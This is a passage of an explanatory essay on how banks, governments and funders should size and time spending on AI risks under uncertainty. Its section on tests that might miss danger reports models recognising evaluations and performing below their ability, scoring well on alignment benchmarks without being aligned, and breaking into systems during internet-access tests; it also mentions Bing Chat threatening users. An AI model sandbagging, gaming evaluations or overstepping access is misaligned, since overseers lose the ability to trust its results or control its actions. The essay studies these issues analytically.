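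The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern because Cook guessed how difficult the problem is and how quickly returns to spending fall, and assumed that a single funder controls all the money. Cook also expected the gains to be smaller in a more robust version of the model. Both sets of timelines date from December 2022, so a funder would need to replace them before using the model now.

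### Whether policy should wait for evidence

Governments face the same problem with a much larger budget and much slower decisions. Bengio and colleagues attribute the "evidence dilemma" partly to gaps in the science and partly to AI developers knowing things that outsiders don't, such as what went wrong during training. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any they sell. Capabilities improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. A finding that is useful when a government starts drafting a law may be out of date by the time the law takes effect. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a policy, and people who agree with their description of the problem disagree about what to do.

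One group wants strong evidence before governments impose strict rules. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. Governor Gavin Newsom used similar reasoning when he vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The investor Martin Casado said governments should first understand the *marginal risk*, meaning how much AI adds to the dangers of existing computer systems.

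This view is reasonable because a strict rule can be expensive and hard to repeal, and if it targets the wrong danger, it may take money and attention from the right one. Waiting can be the best choice when better evidence is likely to arrive soon and a mistake would be hard to undo. Marginal risk is also the right quantity to use for many decisions. For example, the bank should pay for a special defence against AI agents only to the extent that the defence stops thefts the bank's ordinary controls would miss.

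Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that a poor understanding of the risks can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce information.

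The bank can make the same mistake with its own rules. Suppose its board refuses to spend anything on defenses against AI theft until E is probably $64m. After one high result from the 80% test, the chance of that is only 31%, so the board spends nothing and faces an expected loss of $27.5m instead of $15.7m. A second, independent high result would raise the chance to 64%, which is enough for the board to spend. But the board will get neither result if it also refuses to pay for tests of an unproven threat.

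Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process regulation, including registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. In February 2025, they found that only one of seven jurisdictions, the European Union, had enacted incident reporting, and that none fully required independent assessments. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that several jurisdictions had developed frameworks for transparency and incident reporting, but that these were too new for anyone to know how useful they would be.

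Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased towards reassurance. Companies choose what to disclose, and when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on the causes. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, and a long run without an accident can create false confidence, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger was lost on its tenth launch. They add that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence in order to delay regulation.

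The historical comparison is weaker than the rest of the argument. Tobacco and climate change are famous because the dangers turned out to be real, so a fair test would also include cases where an industry asked for more evidence and was right. The undisclosed ties are a reason to check the article's claims, but they don't show that its standard is wrong.

Casper and colleagues are more persuasive about process rules, although they understate what these rules require. They call the downside of requiring developers to register large models practically negligible, because it is mainly some unnecessary paperwork. But a government gains nothing from collecting reports if it has nobody to read them or no power to respond. They also consider the objection that reporting could lead to stricter regulation later, and answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. That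 is a good answer, since information that could never change a policy would have no value to policymakers.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and co-authors also want incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, though Casper and colleagues complain that they don't say what regulators should do about any of these. The Bommasani article ends with four milestones, which Casper and colleagues find too vague to use. One of them, a blueprint of policy responses to different conditions, is still a good idea, because a government that decides in advance what it would do after each finding can see which findings are worth paying for. The main disagreement is over whether the law should compel developers to produce the evidence.

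### When a test might miss the danger

All of these arguments for gathering evidence assume that a dangerous system would produce a different result from a safe one. In October 2026, reviewers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, questioned whether this was true of one of the most detailed safety assessments available. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models acting on goals that people did not intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would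 detect a higher risk.

A test that would give the same result whether the risk was high or low is worth nothing, however much work went into it. The reviewers' doubt doesn't go that far, but it greatly weakens the reassurance. Their own reason for agreeing also won't hold for long, because each new model is likely to be more capable than the last.

The bank can work out what such a doubt would cost. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but detects a high E only half the time. An all-clear lowers the chance that E is $64m from 10% to 5.3%, and the bank should still spend about $1.1m on defending against AI theft. If it does, the test is worth about $0.5m. But if the board takes the all-clear as proof that E is low and cuts that spending to $0.1m, the expected loss rises to $11.8m, about $0.4m more than without the test.

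AI tests might miss a danger for several reasons. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability. Anthropic says in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its assessment is limited partly because this awareness may be more common than it believes. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, the tests will be least reliable when the danger is greatest. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to score well on alignment benchmarks. Some capability tests have also become too easy. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, so they no longer separate a strong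 model from a stronger one.

A search can also fail because it leaves out relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. The scan left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Staff discovered the missing set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The episode supports Casper and colleagues' view of process rules, because preparing evidence for an outsider led the company to evidence it had missed, even though no law was involved.

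Outside reviewers need enough access, early enough to inform decisions. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. When a company has that power, a favourable review is weaker evidence, because readers might never have seen an unfavourable one. METR had much more access for a second assessment, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, 16 weeks later, which was too late for decisions made in July, though the finding can still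 improve the next one.

Unlike a developer looking for hidden goals, the bank can check its test against cases where it knows the answer. Staff can stage ten thefts without warning the monitoring team. If the monitors catch all ten, the bank can be about 95% confident that they would catch at least 74% of similar thefts. This helps the bank judge how much to rely on a year with no detected thefts, but it applies only to the kinds of theft that staff thought to stage.

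## Deciding how much to spend now and how much later

Tests and record-keeping take time, and criminals may attack before the results arrive. The bank therefore has to decide when to buy a defence as well as how much to spend on it. Money it holds back can still go to whichever threat turns out to be serious, but buys no protection in the meantime.

### The value of waiting

Economists first analysed the advantage of waiting in decisions about land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices such as whether to build in a wild valley. A government that waits may learn how much people value the valley and can still build later, but once it builds, it can't get the wild valley back.

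Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in two periods. Let B(0) be the later benefit of preserving the valley and B(1) the later benefit of developing it. The *option value* of waiting is

E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]},

where E means the expected value. This is the value of perfect information about the two benefits, for a planner who has kept the choice open. It is never negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists three conditions for this value to exist: uncertainty, a cost or benefit that nobody can reverse, and a chance to learn.

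Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied the idea to security in 2003, using an example that *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) later extended. A company can hire consultants for the rest of the year for a non-refundable fee of $1m. They will save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal chances, and after one month the company will know which. Hiring them now has an expected net benefit of $440,000. If the company waits a month, it will hire them only if the saving is high, which raises the expected net benefit to $600,000, so the option to wait is worth $160,000. Waiting avoids a 50% chance of losing $520,000 but carries a 50% chance of missing $200,000 in savings in the first month.

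Better information can remove the reason to wait. For example, other companies might share their experience, letting this company predict its saving with 85% accuracy. It should then hire the consultants at once if the prediction is favorable and otherwise wait a month, for an expected benefit of $646,000. This plan has a higher expected benefit than always waiting, as long as the accuracy is above 72%.

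Gordon and colleagues think option value helps explain why companies often spend heavily only after a breach. The retailer Target, for example, sped up a $100m plan to introduce chip cards after criminals broke into its systems in 2013. But managers who had neglected the risk would behave the same way. Learning is also cheap in the numerical example, where the month of waiting costs the company at most $200,000, whereas Target had to suffer a major breach to learn.

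### When waiting costs more than it saves

Suppose the bank can pay $2m for a defence against a new kind of attack. There is a 20% chance that the threat is real, in which case the defence would prevent a single loss of $24m. In a year the bank will know whether it is real. Acting now is worth

0.2 × 24 − 2 = $2.8m.

If the bank waits, it pays only if the threat turns out to be real, so waiting is worth 0.2 × (24 − 2) = $4.4m, provided the attackers don't strike first. If q is the chance that a real threat strikes during the year, waiting is worth $4.4m × (1 − q). This is less than the $2.8m from spending now once q passes about 36%, or about 3.7% a month.

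| Chance that the threat is real | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if no strike comes first | Waiting loses once q passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $0.4m | $2.2m | 82% |
| 20% | $2.8m | $4.4m | 36% |
| 50% | $10.0m | $11.0m | 9% |

The 36% threshold applies to the chance of an early strike *if the threat is real*. If that chance were 36%, the overall chance of a strike that year would be only about 7%, because the threat probably isn't real. A board that compared the 7% with the threshold would wait when it should act.

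The threshold also depends on how much of the money the bank could get back. If it could recover half of the $2m once it found that the threat wasn't real, acting now would be worth $3.6m and the threshold would fall to 18%. This is a reason to rent a new defence by the month, even at a somewhat higher price.

Lead time can strengthen the case for starting early. Suppose attackers can't strike in the first year but may in the second. If the defence worked immediately, the bank could safely wait for the answer. If the defence takes a year to build, waiting would leave the bank unprotected throughout the second year, so it should start now if the chance of a strike that year is above one in three.

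Lead time can also make waiting the better choice. Suppose a real threat has a 40% chance of striking each year. If the defence works immediately, the bank should buy it now, because acting now is worth $2.8m and waiting about $2.6m. But if the defence takes a year to build, starting now is worth only $0.9m and waiting $1.5m, because an attack in the first year would succeed either way. When an attack could come that soon, the bank should look for a defence it can deploy sooner.

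The bank may also be able to pay for a shorter lead time. In the earlier case where attackers can strike only in the second year, if there is a 50% chance that they do, starting the full defence now is worth $2.8m and waiting is worth $2.0m. If the bank could spend $0.5m now on design and contracts, and then finish the defence at once for another $1.5m if the threat proved real, the plan would be worth $4.0m.

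The bank can hold back part of its $8m for the same reason. Suppose again that E has a 90% chance of being $1m and a 10% chance of being $64m, that a perfect test will reveal its value during the year, and that the bank can't move money it has already spent. Holding money back is worthwhile only if the result arrives within about five months. If it takes three months, the bank should keep about $1.3m in reserve, which lowers its expected loss by about $0.25m. If it takes six, the bank should spend everything in January, because too much fraud and theft would get through while the money sat unused.

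### Preparing for early or late AI

A philanthropic funder that wants to make advanced AI safer doesn't know how long it has. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for a scenario in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, by 2035, with work for one in which it arrives in the following 50 years. Almost everyone thought the late scenario much more likely, Cotton-Barratt wrote, but work on the early one might still deserve more attention. His reason was that only people already working can prepare for early AI, while many more will have time to prepare for late AI.

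The model assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Each doubling of the total work then adds about the same chance of solving it, so one more unit of work is worth less in proportion to the total. With S for soon and L for later, the value of work on early AI relative to work on late AI is

[p(S) / p(L)] × [n(S) / n(L)] × [r(L) / r(S)].

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work was about three times as valuable if it prepared for early AI.

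That calculation ignores the possibility that work attracts more work. If both fields grow exponentially, adding 1% to the work done so far makes the total 1% larger at every later date, which favors the field where 1% takes less work. The researchers' median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much past work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt chose the two versions to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The individual estimates vary widely, and the lowest ones for direct work multiply to about 0.1 and the highest to about 150.

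Later forecasts cast doubt on the premise that AI would probably come late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that several independent methods point to earlier dates, and that some heads of leading laboratories forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. It warns that if these forecasts are right, many preparations may not be ready in time. Cotton-Barratt's ratio of 0.22 implies an 18% chance of the early scenario, assuming AI arrives in one of the two periods. If the two scenarios were equally likely, the result for direct work would rise from 3.3 to 15 and the result for growth from 0.66 to 3. The growth result favours focusing on the early scenario once the chance of that scenario passes 25%.

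But the other ratios have changed too. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168m to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and was on track for over $1bn in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). It has also set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years. As more money goes to early scenarios, the next dollar there does less good. If both scenarios were equally likely and received the same total amount of work, the result for direct work would be only 1.5.

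Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the world would otherwise go well. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027, partly because institutions would have longer to prepare. If the two dates were equally likely, people should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk by 30% to 50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. Experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, but funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. The percentages come from two people's guesses about matters such as coups and Chinese influence, so the distinction between researchers and funders is more useful than the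 numbers.

### How fast a funder should spend

Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model of spending on AGI safety turns beliefs about timing into a yearly budget. In the model, a funder can pay for research or for influence over AI developers, and unspent money grows. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were actually spending no more than 3%.

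| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

These are approximate average shares of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. (Elsewhere the post puts the two lowest figures in the last column between 6% and 9%.) Difficulty has opposite effects in the top and bottom rows because, in the model, the chance of success rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as the funder becomes better prepared. If the problem is hard, the funder does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part, but it only has time to do that if AGI is far off.

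In the model, it also helps to keep some money for the end. If funders could recognise that AGI was about a year away and spend 20% of their money in that year, the model's measure of success would be 56% higher than with no warning. The prospect of a warning slightly raised the best rate of early spending, so it doesn't justify spending less at the start.

The schedule is now mainly of historical interest. It assumed that capital for AI safety was growing by 20% a year, and it listed the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders. The foundation's parent company went bankrupt less than a month later, which shows that unspent money can be lost. A reader of Cook and Corlouer's post also thought it suspicious that spending peaked after the most likely date for AGI. A late peak can make sense if capital is growing fast enough, but the best schedule then depends heavily on the growth forecast.

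*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety* uses a simpler model and recommends spending 5% a year if AGI is a decade away. If the median date is a century away, it recommends spending nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. In both models, the recommended spending is faster when AGI is closer. But for timelines of about a decade, their rates differ by a factor of at least five, so a funder can rely on that general pattern more than on any particular percentage.

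Coefficient Giving's spending has moved in that direction, growing about sixfold in two years. It doesn't give the total as a share of its capital, so nobody can check it against the schedule. Its main argument is that organisations need months or years to hire and make plans, so money they receive now is worth more than money that arrives in two years. It also expects a wave of new donations, and wants organisations to be large enough to use them well. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026), written before the US midterm elections, argues that in politics, too, a dollar in 2026 could buy things that a dollar in 2028 could not. There are still limits on how quickly a funder can spend, and Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its own growth.

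### Early safety research at an AI developer

A developer has to choose when to do safety research as its models become more capable. In Gan's model of a laboratory's compute, the monthly hazard of a catastrophe is

[h(F) + k(F) × g] × e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the best model, g is how fast capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The function h measures the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and k the danger of training a stronger one. Adding about 0.7 to S halves every later hazard, so knowledge that arrives early protects more of the dangerous period.

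Gan gives the laboratory a fixed allowance for extra safety research, equal to about two months of the services its customers would normally receive. If the laboratory spreads this evenly, safety research gets about 15% of compute instead of 5%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. If it uses the same allowance early, the chance falls to 51%, so timing accounts for about 7 of the 24 percentage points of reduction. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its final level.

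Customers also lose less when the laboratory moves a given share of its compute to safety research early, because it has fewer chips and weaker models then.

If the chance of catastrophe without the extra research is 25%, the early schedule lowers it to 14%. In both cases it removes about half of the cumulative hazard, so the benefit doesn't require a very pessimistic starting figure. But it depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan set the productivity so that an initial 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a judgment taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also assumes that knowledge gained from early systems works just as well on later ones.

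### Will early work still be useful?

Critics of early spending can reasonably doubt that last assumption, because researchers may study systems that differ greatly from the ones that turn out to be dangerous, just as a bank might train a detector on agents that criminals stop using within a year. A commenter on the forum post *Broad timelines* expects most work aimed at early AI to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks that work aimed at late AI would be less useful if AI comes early. That is one person's impression, but it fits the fact that researchers can test their ideas on systems that already exist.

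Later AI might also do the same work more cheaply. Forethought's note points out that once an AI system can do a research job, a funder could employ as many copies as it could afford, all equally skilled, without having to recruit anyone. If a dollar will buy three times as much useful work in five years, saving it is the better choice unless the chance that the work will come too late is above two-thirds. (This ignores interest and falling returns.)

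Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) tests both objections with a related model. In the model, a laboratory pauses capability research once, for 12 months, and moves that compute to safety research before resuming development. Without the pause, development would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. The table shows when the pause should begin, depending on whether better AI makes safety research more productive and how much early knowledge survives.

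| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk from the best start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

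Waiting helps noticeably only when both objections are true, and even then it gains three points. Losing half of the early knowledge does much more damage, but starting later undoes little of that damage. Waiting also leaves the earlier models less safe. Eventually, a pause stops helping. With unchanged productivity and no loss of knowledge, pausing for another month after about month 17 adds more danger than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little development left to protect.

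This is good evidence against waiting for modest improvements in AI research tools, but weaker evidence against waiting for very large ones. Gan's table stops at a tripling of productivity, and AI might raise it by much more. The model also begins when AI can fully automate software engineering, so it can't show whether a funder should have spent its money five years earlier.

The bank has little to gain by postponing a limit on large transfers, because the limit should still work next year whatever AI agents criminals use. A detector trained on this year's agents may soon be useless, so the bank would do better to rent one than buy one.

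## Sizing and splitting public and philanthropic money

The bank counts only its own losses, and its board has already fixed the budget. A government must decide how much its country should give up to reduce a danger that might kill everyone in it. A foundation must choose between funding work on that danger and funding causes such as malaria, where it can estimate fairly well how many lives its money saves. Both have the bank's trouble with E on a much larger scale, and both must also decide how much weight to give people who haven't been born.

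### How much a country should spend

US agencies decide how much to spend on safety by valuing a life at about $10m. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applied the same method to AI. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000).

In the model, people spend a share s of their income on reducing a risk of extinction that arrives once, at the end of a period of T years. The best share satisfies

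s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk, δ, falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of the rest of a person's life, V, is about 180 times their yearly consumption. Jones first tries deliberately low values. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

The full model also needs a rule for how money reduces the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which no amount of money could remove. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values, drawing the risk from 0–2% and the removable share from 0–100%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

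A country should spend nothing when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and W is what removing all of it would be worth, in years of GDP. In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money were only a fifth as effective, it would be 0.6, and the country should spend nothing.

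These results look much too high by Jones's own value of a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but in the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10m a life. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to mix units, because it measures spending against ten years of income but the value of life against one year of consumption. If both are in years, T drops out of the condition for zero spending, and the baseline figure falls from 3 to 0.3. Optimal spending in the model is then zero for a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. With the ranges from the simulations, spending would be worthwhile in about one run in six, instead of two in three. The quick estimate of 1.8% would fall to about 0.2%. Jones still concludes in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP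 a year is justified in most cases.

The corrected model still supports heavy spending for anyone who thinks the risk is high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that these are guesses, but the effectiveness of the spending, ξ, is even harder to estimate. Jones draws ξ from almost the whole range between 0 and 1, which is reasonable because no country has ever spent 1% of its GDP on AI safety, so the effect of doing so has never been measured.

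The amounts that funders actually spend are easier to justify. Removing a 1% risk of death for about 340 million Americans would be worth $34tn, so $1bn is well spent if it removes 1/34,000 of that risk. That is a small reduction, but nobody can check whether a programme has achieved it, because no measurement could distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.99997%. The money could even increase the risk, for instance if safety research made a dangerous product easier to sell.

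A country willing to spend several percent of its GDP on AI would also have to consider pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that it can't evaluate these risks one at a time. Suppose a country would permanently give up 20% of its consumption to avert either of two catastrophes, and averting each would cost 18%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But once the country has paid for the first, it is poorer, so giving up another 18% is a greater sacrifice.

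In Martin and Pindyck's model, benefits add up and costs multiply. If a country would pay a share w to avert a catastrophe and the project costs a share τ, then

B = (1 − w)^(1 − γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1 − γ) − 1,

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. The best set of projects is the one for which 1 plus the sum of the Bs, divided by the product of the (1 + K)s, is largest. In the example, with γ at 2, this score is 1 for doing nothing, 1.025 for averting one catastrophe and 1.009 for averting both. The country should avert one and live with the other. When each project costs a tiny fraction of consumption, the interaction almost disappears, so a foundation can safely judge its grants separately. A government planning on the scale that Jones proposes can't.

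### Counting people who don't exist yet

Jones's baseline excludes future generations. Valuing one future generation, as large as the present population, raises the 15.8% to 29.5%. Some philosophers give future generations much more weight. Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives.

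Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but argues that such calculations contain other mistakes. Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction applies to the total risk over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century would have to be less than about two in a million. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. Bostrom's reduction therefore requires a risk roughly 100,000 times lower than these estimates, and requires it to stay that low in distant centuries that people today can hardly influence.

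Estimates can also go wrong by treating one danger as the only one. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a $250bn biosecurity programme that cuts biological risk by 1%, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. If the extinction risk from all causes is 20% a century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, so preventing one cause of extinction saves far fewer lives. Thorstad recalculated the cost per year of life saved, first with this background risk and then also assuming that the programme reduces risk only this century.

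| Biological catastrophes expected per century | Original estimate | With a total risk of 20% a century | And with benefits in this century only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1m |

The best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100, which is better than every figure in the last column. Thorstad adds that these estimates assume a large and steady population, although standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below one billion.

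In this calculation, surviving this century gains humanity less if the future is very dangerous. High levels of risk, which people often cite as a reason to work on preventing extinction, can therefore weaken the case for it. With a total risk of 1% a century instead of 20%, the top row's last figure falls to between $13 and $50.

Thorstad's figures depend on the risk staying constant across centuries. Suppose a project cuts this century's risk from 20% to 10%. If every later century also carries a 20% risk, the project adds half a century to humanity's expected future. If the risk instead drops to 0.01% per century after this one, and humanity could last a million years, the project adds about 630 centuries. Many people who work on AI risk expect a similar drop because they think either AI will cause a catastrophe soon or people will learn to control it. Their conclusion depends on that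 belief, which nobody can test in advance. Jones's main calculation doesn't depend on it, because it counts only people already alive.

### Dividing money among causes

When a foundation compares a malaria grant with an AI safety grant, its estimate for the first rests largely on trials and its estimate for the second mostly on judgment. Those who would put evidence first have a good statistical reason. James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to have overestimated it.

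Suppose a foundation is comparing ten grants, each of which truly does one unit of good per dollar. If its estimates have a standard error of 0.5, the best-looking grant will appear to do about 1.8 units per dollar, on average. If the standard error is 5, that figure rises to about 8.7. A foundation that takes its estimates at face value will therefore tend to favor the fields where those estimates are least certain.

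The remedy is to move each estimate towards the value of a typical grant, and to move the noisiest estimates furthest. If grants vary around a mean m with variance s², and an estimate e has an error variance of v, the best guess is

(v × m + s² × e) / (v + s²).

Suppose the prior for a grant's cost-effectiveness has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Combining this prior with an estimate of 5 and a standard error of 0.5 for a malaria grant gives 4.2. For an AI safety grant with an estimate of 20 and a standard error of 10, the result is only 1.2. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this reasoning in 2011 to explain why GiveWell didn't take such estimates literally. GiveWell directed $397m in one recent year, and its threshold for funding a programme was eight times the cost-effectiveness of its benchmark.

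But the AI grant falls behind in this example only because the formula assumes that hardly any grants are outstandingly good. Suppose instead that the value of grants typically varies by a factor of three, that the AI estimate could be wrong by a similar factor, and that the malaria estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.2. The best guesses are then about 4.9 for malaria and 6.0 for AI. The value of early research on a neglected problem may well vary this much, but funders can't be sure without a long record of AI safety grants with known results, which they don't have.

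People who maximize expected value add that evidence-based rules tend to treat a danger as zero until it has happened. A foundation that makes hundreds of grants can also tolerate most of them failing, so it has less reason than the bank to avoid long shots. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whom Jones cites, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending to prevent catastrophes without counting future people.

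Expected-value estimates are much less convincing when they multiply tiny probabilities by huge numbers of lives. At $5,000 a life, $500,000 spent on bed nets saves about 100 people. With Bostrom's figure of 10 million billion future lives, a $500,000 AI grant would match the bed nets by lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 100 trillion. Nobody can tell whether a grant has lowered the risk by that much, so a foundation that accepted this reasoning could justify almost any project.

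Worldview diversification lets a funder avoid committing entirely to either side. The funder gives a substantial budget to each worldview it finds plausible, where a worldview is a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as the belief that animals' suffering counts as much as people's. Karnofsky proposed the approach in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and a newsletter by Jeremy Klemin lists it among the concepts essential to the organisation's grantmaking. Returns usually fall as spending on one cause rises, so the first money for a second cause may achieve a lot. Karnofsky also thought that people with different worldviews might agree in advance to share the money if they didn't know which worldview would turn out to have the most support.

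A funder still has to choose the shares, and there is no agreed method. Splitting one worldview into two closely related ones can double its budget, even though nothing else has changed. Dividing money in proportion to belief can also waste it, as the bank example shows. Suppose the bank's two worldviews are the advisers' 90% chance that E is $1m and their 10% chance that it is $64m. The bank would spend about $0.1m against AI theft under the first and $4m under the second, so the weighted average is $0.5m. Its expected loss is then $12.4m, compared with $11.45m for the split that maximizes expected value. The average does worse because an extra million matters much more to the bank if E is high.

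The bank doesn't need worldview diversification because it measures success in dollars under both of its views. A foundation that has to compare a child's life with the welfare of hens, or with the existence of future people, has no common unit. Diversification is therefore easier to defend for the foundation than for a bank with two opinions about how likely an attack is.

### Who pays for work on AI risk

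Coefficient Giving appears to be the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It directed over $1bn to all its causes in 2025, about a third of it to AI safety. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352m to AI safety, more than in all of 2025. The table compares the main recent commitments with money for other causes.

| Funder and purpose | Amount | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351m | 2025 |
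| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | Over $1bn (expected) | 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving, GiveWell's recommendations | $1bn | 2026 |
| Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations, AI's effects on society | $500m | Five years |
| Anthropic, AI's effects on jobs | $200m | Not stated |
| UK government, AI Security Institute | About £66m | Each year |

By these figures, philanthropists spend much less on AI's present effects than on its catastrophic risks. But the figures cover only philanthropy, and most of the money that goes to present harms comes from victims, companies and public authorities, who already have reasons to pay. For example, banks' fraud teams deal with cloned voices, and consumer agencies and courts deal with unsafe products.

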